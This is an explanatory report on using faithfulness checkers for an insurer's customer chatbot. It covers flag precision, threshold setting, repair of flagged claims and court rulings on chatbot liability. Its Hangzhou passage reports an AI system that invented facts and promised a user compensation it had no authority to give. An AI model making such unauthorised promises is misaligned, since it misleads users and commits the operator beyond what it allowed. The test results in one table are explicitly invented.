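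If a contract has five exceptions, one of the four lawyers whom Enguehard and colleagues interviewed checks for omissions by making sure all five are in the answer. But lawyers often disagreed about what an answer needed. On the public contracts, two lawyers gave the same correctness rating to 77% of answers, or 88% when LeMAJ had already split the answers into points. For relevance, which includes whether anything important is missing, they agreed on only 53% and 54% respectively. If an automated judge's relevance ratings had matched one lawyer's perfectly, they would therefore have differed from the other lawyer's on almost half of the answers.

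## Using a checker on a live chatbot

Most of what a live chatbot tells customers is probably supported by the source document, so even if a checker is fairly accurate, most of its flags will be false alarms. How much that matters depends on what happens to a flagged answer and how much harm a missed error does.

### How many flags are right

Suppose an insurer runs a checker on 1,000 claims from its chatbot, 50 of which are unsupported. The checker accepts 89% of supported claims and catches 67% of unsupported ones. These rates are close to the averages Hobbs and Hinson measured for each of the two decision models in GauntletScore. The table compares the results with those at a hypothetical stricter threshold. The review times assume four minutes per flagged claim, roughly what Seo and colleagues' reviewers needed.

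| | Measured rates | Stricter threshold (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted | 89% | 70% |
| Unsupported claims caught | 67% | 90% |
| Errors caught | 34 | 45 |
| Errors missed | 16 | 5 |
| False alarms | 105 | 285 |
| Share of flags that are right | 24% | 14% |
| Review time | 9 hours | 22 hours |

At the measured rates, only about one in four flagged claims is an error. The checker still helps, because errors make up 5% of all claims but only 2% of those it accepts. The stricter threshold catches 11 more errors but raises 180 more false alarms, about 16 for each extra error caught.

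If u is the share of claims that are unsupported, c the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of supported claims that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = u × c / (u × c + (1 − u) × f).

If 20% of the chatbot's claims are unsupported, the measured rates imply that 60% of the claims the checker flags are actually unsupported. If only 1% are unsupported, that share falls to 6%. So as the chatbot improves, more of the checker's flags are false alarms, even if the checker's own error rates stay the same.

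### What to do with a flagged answer

The insurer can withhold the answer, quote the policy instead, have a model rewrite the answer, or send it to a person.

Withholding every flagged answer is simple, but at the measured error rates it would block 37% of fully supported answers, assuming each answer contains four claims and the checker's mistakes are independent. Sending every flagged answer to a person avoids that loss but makes customers wait, and reviewers may stop paying attention if three flags in four are wrong. Having a model rewrite flagged answers keeps the conversation going, but the model may make another mistake, so the new answer also needs to be checked.

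Quoting the policy seems the best default for questions about cover. A false alarm then does little harm, because the customer still gets a correct answer, though in less friendly language. But the software has to quote every relevant passage, including any exclusion on another page.

### Deleting, replacing and rewriting claims

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared three automatic repairs in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The procedure had three steps:

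1. A trained detector flagged 916 of 2,700 responses from RAGTruth. Annotators had found errors in 740 of these. The detector missed another 203 flawed responses, which therefore got no repair.
2. A program split the flagged responses into 7,926 claims, and a Qwen model estimated the probability that the source supported each one.
3. The program repaired the 3,014 claims with a probability below 0.5. It either deleted the claim, replaced it with a similar passage from the source, or had a smaller Qwen model rewrite it. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the program tried a simpler repair or deleted the claim.

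In one example, a claim combined an arrest date that wasn't in the source with a possible 15-year prison sentence that the source did mention. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it removed only the date. Replacing a claim could go badly wrong, and in one case it swapped a claim about a restaurant's ambience for a complaint about its menu.

Three language models then judged the results. The last three columns show the share of responses in which each judge still found an error.

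| Repair | Text kept | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% | 91% | 99% |
| Delete | 64% | 54% | 65% | 95% |
| Replace | 75% | 62% | 69% | 96% |
| Rewrite | 80% | 65% | 71% | 98% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but the percentages are unreliable because, before any repair, the judges flagged errors in 74% to 98% of the responses that annotators had marked as clean. An answer can also score better by saying less, since an empty answer contains no errors. Nobody tested whether the repaired answers were still useful.

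The bigger problem was that much of the content sent for repair was correct. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to the annotators' markings. The Qwen model caught 1,035 of the 1,206 unsupported claims among them, a recall of 0.858. But it also flagged 1,549 claims that the annotators did not mark, so its precision was only 0.401. Deleting the flagged claims therefore removed about three apparently sound claims for every two unsupported ones.

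The program also edited 83.5% of the 176 responses that annotators marked as clean. Deletion left an average of 75% of their text, and rewriting left 90%. Some of these edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed.

Precision would probably be lower on a live chatbot. In the study, the detector had already selected suspicious responses, so 17% of the matched claims were unsupported. If only 5% of a live chatbot's claims were unsupported and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 14% of the model's flags would be right.

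Deleting a correct sentence can also create the error that the insurer most wants to avoid. Suppose a correct answer says that the policy covers burst pipes, that the customer must report the damage within 14 days, and that a home left empty for more than 30 days in a row is not covered. If the checker wrongly flags the sentence about the empty home, deleting it removes the exclusion from the answer. None of the three repairs checks for missing conditions. Rewriting might restore one, but only if the checker flags the sentence that should have included it.

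### Why the threshold needs resetting

Mulakkayala and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, but also calculated results for other thresholds. Compared with 0.5, at 0.1 the Qwen model would have flagged 451 fewer sound claims but missed 83 more errors. At 0.9, it would have caught 63 more errors but flagged 668 more sound claims.

The share of claims sent to repair at the same threshold also varied with the material. It was 50% for question answering and 34% for summaries. The threshold of 0.5 was close to the median probability of support for question answering (0.56) but far below the median for summaries (0.97).

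Hobbs and Hinson's results vary even more. With a threshold of 0.5, one of their decision models caught 37% of the unsupported claims in one set of news summaries and 84% of those in a set of chatbot answers. It flagged 2% of the supported claims in interview summaries but 30% of those in answers to experts' questions. An insurer can't assume that a threshold that works for its help pages will also work for its policy booklets.

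To set a threshold, the insurer needs labelled answers about each kind of document. It can then calculate the catch rate and the false-alarm rate at several thresholds and choose the best trade-off. It should measure the final result on other clauses, because a threshold usually performs better on the examples used to choose it than on new ones. The insurer should measure again whenever the checker, prompt or policy format changes.

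### A small local test

Published benchmarks don't report how well a checker detects dropped conditions, but an insurer can test this on its own documents:

1. Choose 100 real clauses that customers ask about, including some with an exclusion on another page. Write a question and a correct answer for each.
2. Make three flawed copies of each answer. Drop one condition from the first, add a condition to the second and alter one in the third, leaving everything else unchanged.
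3. Have two experts label all 400 answers against the full policy, without telling them which changes were made. A third expert settles disagreements, and answers that remain debatable go into a separate group.
4. Run the checker on each answer separately and count the flags for each type.

Here are invented results, assuming that the experts confirmed all the intended labels.

| Type of answer | Answers | Flagged | 95% confidence interval |
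|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 11% | 5–17% |
| Altered condition | 100 | 90% | 84–96% |
| Added condition | 100 | 75% | 67–83% |
| Dropped condition | 100 | 20% | 12–28% |

The checker catches 62% of the flawed answers overall, but it almost entirely fails to detect dropped conditions, flagging answers with this flaw only slightly more often than correct ones. Because each flawed answer is paired with a correct version, the insurer can also look for pairs in which the checker flagged both answers. In those pairs, the checker probably wasn't reacting to the missing condition.

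The intervals come from the usual approximation

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the share flagged and n is the number of answers. If the checker catches 67 of 100 dropped conditions, the interval runs from 58% to 76%. With only 25 examples, the margin would be about 18 percentage points either way, and with 400 it would be under five. Published results can be just as uncertain. The interval for GauntletScore's balanced accuracy on AggreFact-CNN runs from 69.8% to 83.0%.

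One hundred examples per type is enough to reveal a serious weakness, but not to choose between two similar checkers. The insurer should also add any real mistakes its chatbot has made, since artificial errors can be easier to detect than real ones. Using a language model to label the answers would be risky, as Chen and colleagues' test with noisy labels showed.

Three-quarters of the answers in this test are flawed, so it can't show what share of flags will be right in daily use. To estimate that share, experts need to label a random sample of claims from live answers, including answers the checker accepted. If 15 of 300 claims are unsupported, the estimated rate is 5%, with an interval of about 2.5% to 7.5%. Across that interval, with the catch and false-alarm rates from the start of this section, between one in seven and one in three flags would be right.

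### What a missed exclusion costs

The stricter threshold in the first table is worth using if a missed error costs more than about 16 times as much as a false alarm. If reviewing a false alarm costs a hypothetical C$5, a missed error would have to cost more than about C$80.

A single error can cost far more than that. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages in the Moffatt case. A Canadian BMW dealer paid $5,000 extra for a used car after a chatbot error, as Edelstein reports in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*. But many customers never act on a wrong answer. If one missed error in ten leads to a loss of C$650, the average cost per missed error is C$65, and the looser threshold is slightly cheaper.

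The insurer's own losses are also an incomplete measure. A customer who relies on an answer that omits an exclusion may later complain or sue. But if the answer invents a condition, the customer may never ask for payment, which saves the insurer money and leaves no complaint to count. A fair calculation would include the customer's loss in both cases.

Two German rulings from May 2026 raise the potential cost to companies of unsupported chatbot claims. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the operator of a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had described its two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither doctor was a specialist, and the clinic's website had never said they were. The company argued that it had given the chatbot only the company's own accurate web pages and FAQs. If that is right, a checker comparing the answer with those pages should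 have returned "not found".

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the company responsible anyway. It treated the chatbot as a tool under the company's control and rejected the argument that customers know AI makes mistakes. Future violations can bring fines of up to €250,000 each. The court allowed an appeal.

The court added that the company should have expected questions about its doctors' qualifications and secured the answers before launch. This supports testing a chatbot on the questions customers are most likely to ask, which for an insurer include what the policy excludes. The clinic's eventual fix was much narrower, telling the chatbot to answer such questions neutrally and blocking the German word for "specialist". A word filter could block true statements about properly qualified doctors, and it would not catch an answer that leaves out a policy exclusion.

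The other case, LG München I (2026), concerned Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. Two publishers complained that the summaries associated them with scams. Munich's regional court found that some of the statements appeared in none of the linked pages, and it treated those statements as Google's own. It also found that Google could have compared the summaries with the linked pages, which is what a faithfulness checker does. The court held Google liable even though users could follow the links to verify the statements. Google plans to appeal, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*.

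A Berlin court reached a different result in June, in a trademark case about AI Overviews that mentioned branded perfumes alongside cheaper imitations. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the Overviews stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one of them. The court found that Google had not used the trademarks in its own advertising. Because the legal question was different, the case is only weak evidence that staying faithful to sources reduces liability.

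In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim against the developer of an AI system that had invented a university campus and promised the user compensation if it was wrong. Sixth Tone reports that the court held the promise was not binding, because an AI has no legal standing to make one and the developer had not authorised it to speak for the company. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, Chinese courts ask whether the provider was at fault. But this case involved a general AI system answering a question about a university, while an insurer's chatbot answers questions about the insurer's own product.

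Where liability depends on fault, a company could point to a well-tested checker in court as evidence of reasonable care. The checker would probably help less in a case like Hamm's, where the court treated the false statement as the company's own act.

*What the Munich Google ruling means for insurers* (Lucas, 2026) calls the ruling a preview for American insurers. No US court appears to have decided a similar case yet, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). A 2025 California law already bars companies from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable, so records of which errors a company tested for could matter to either side.
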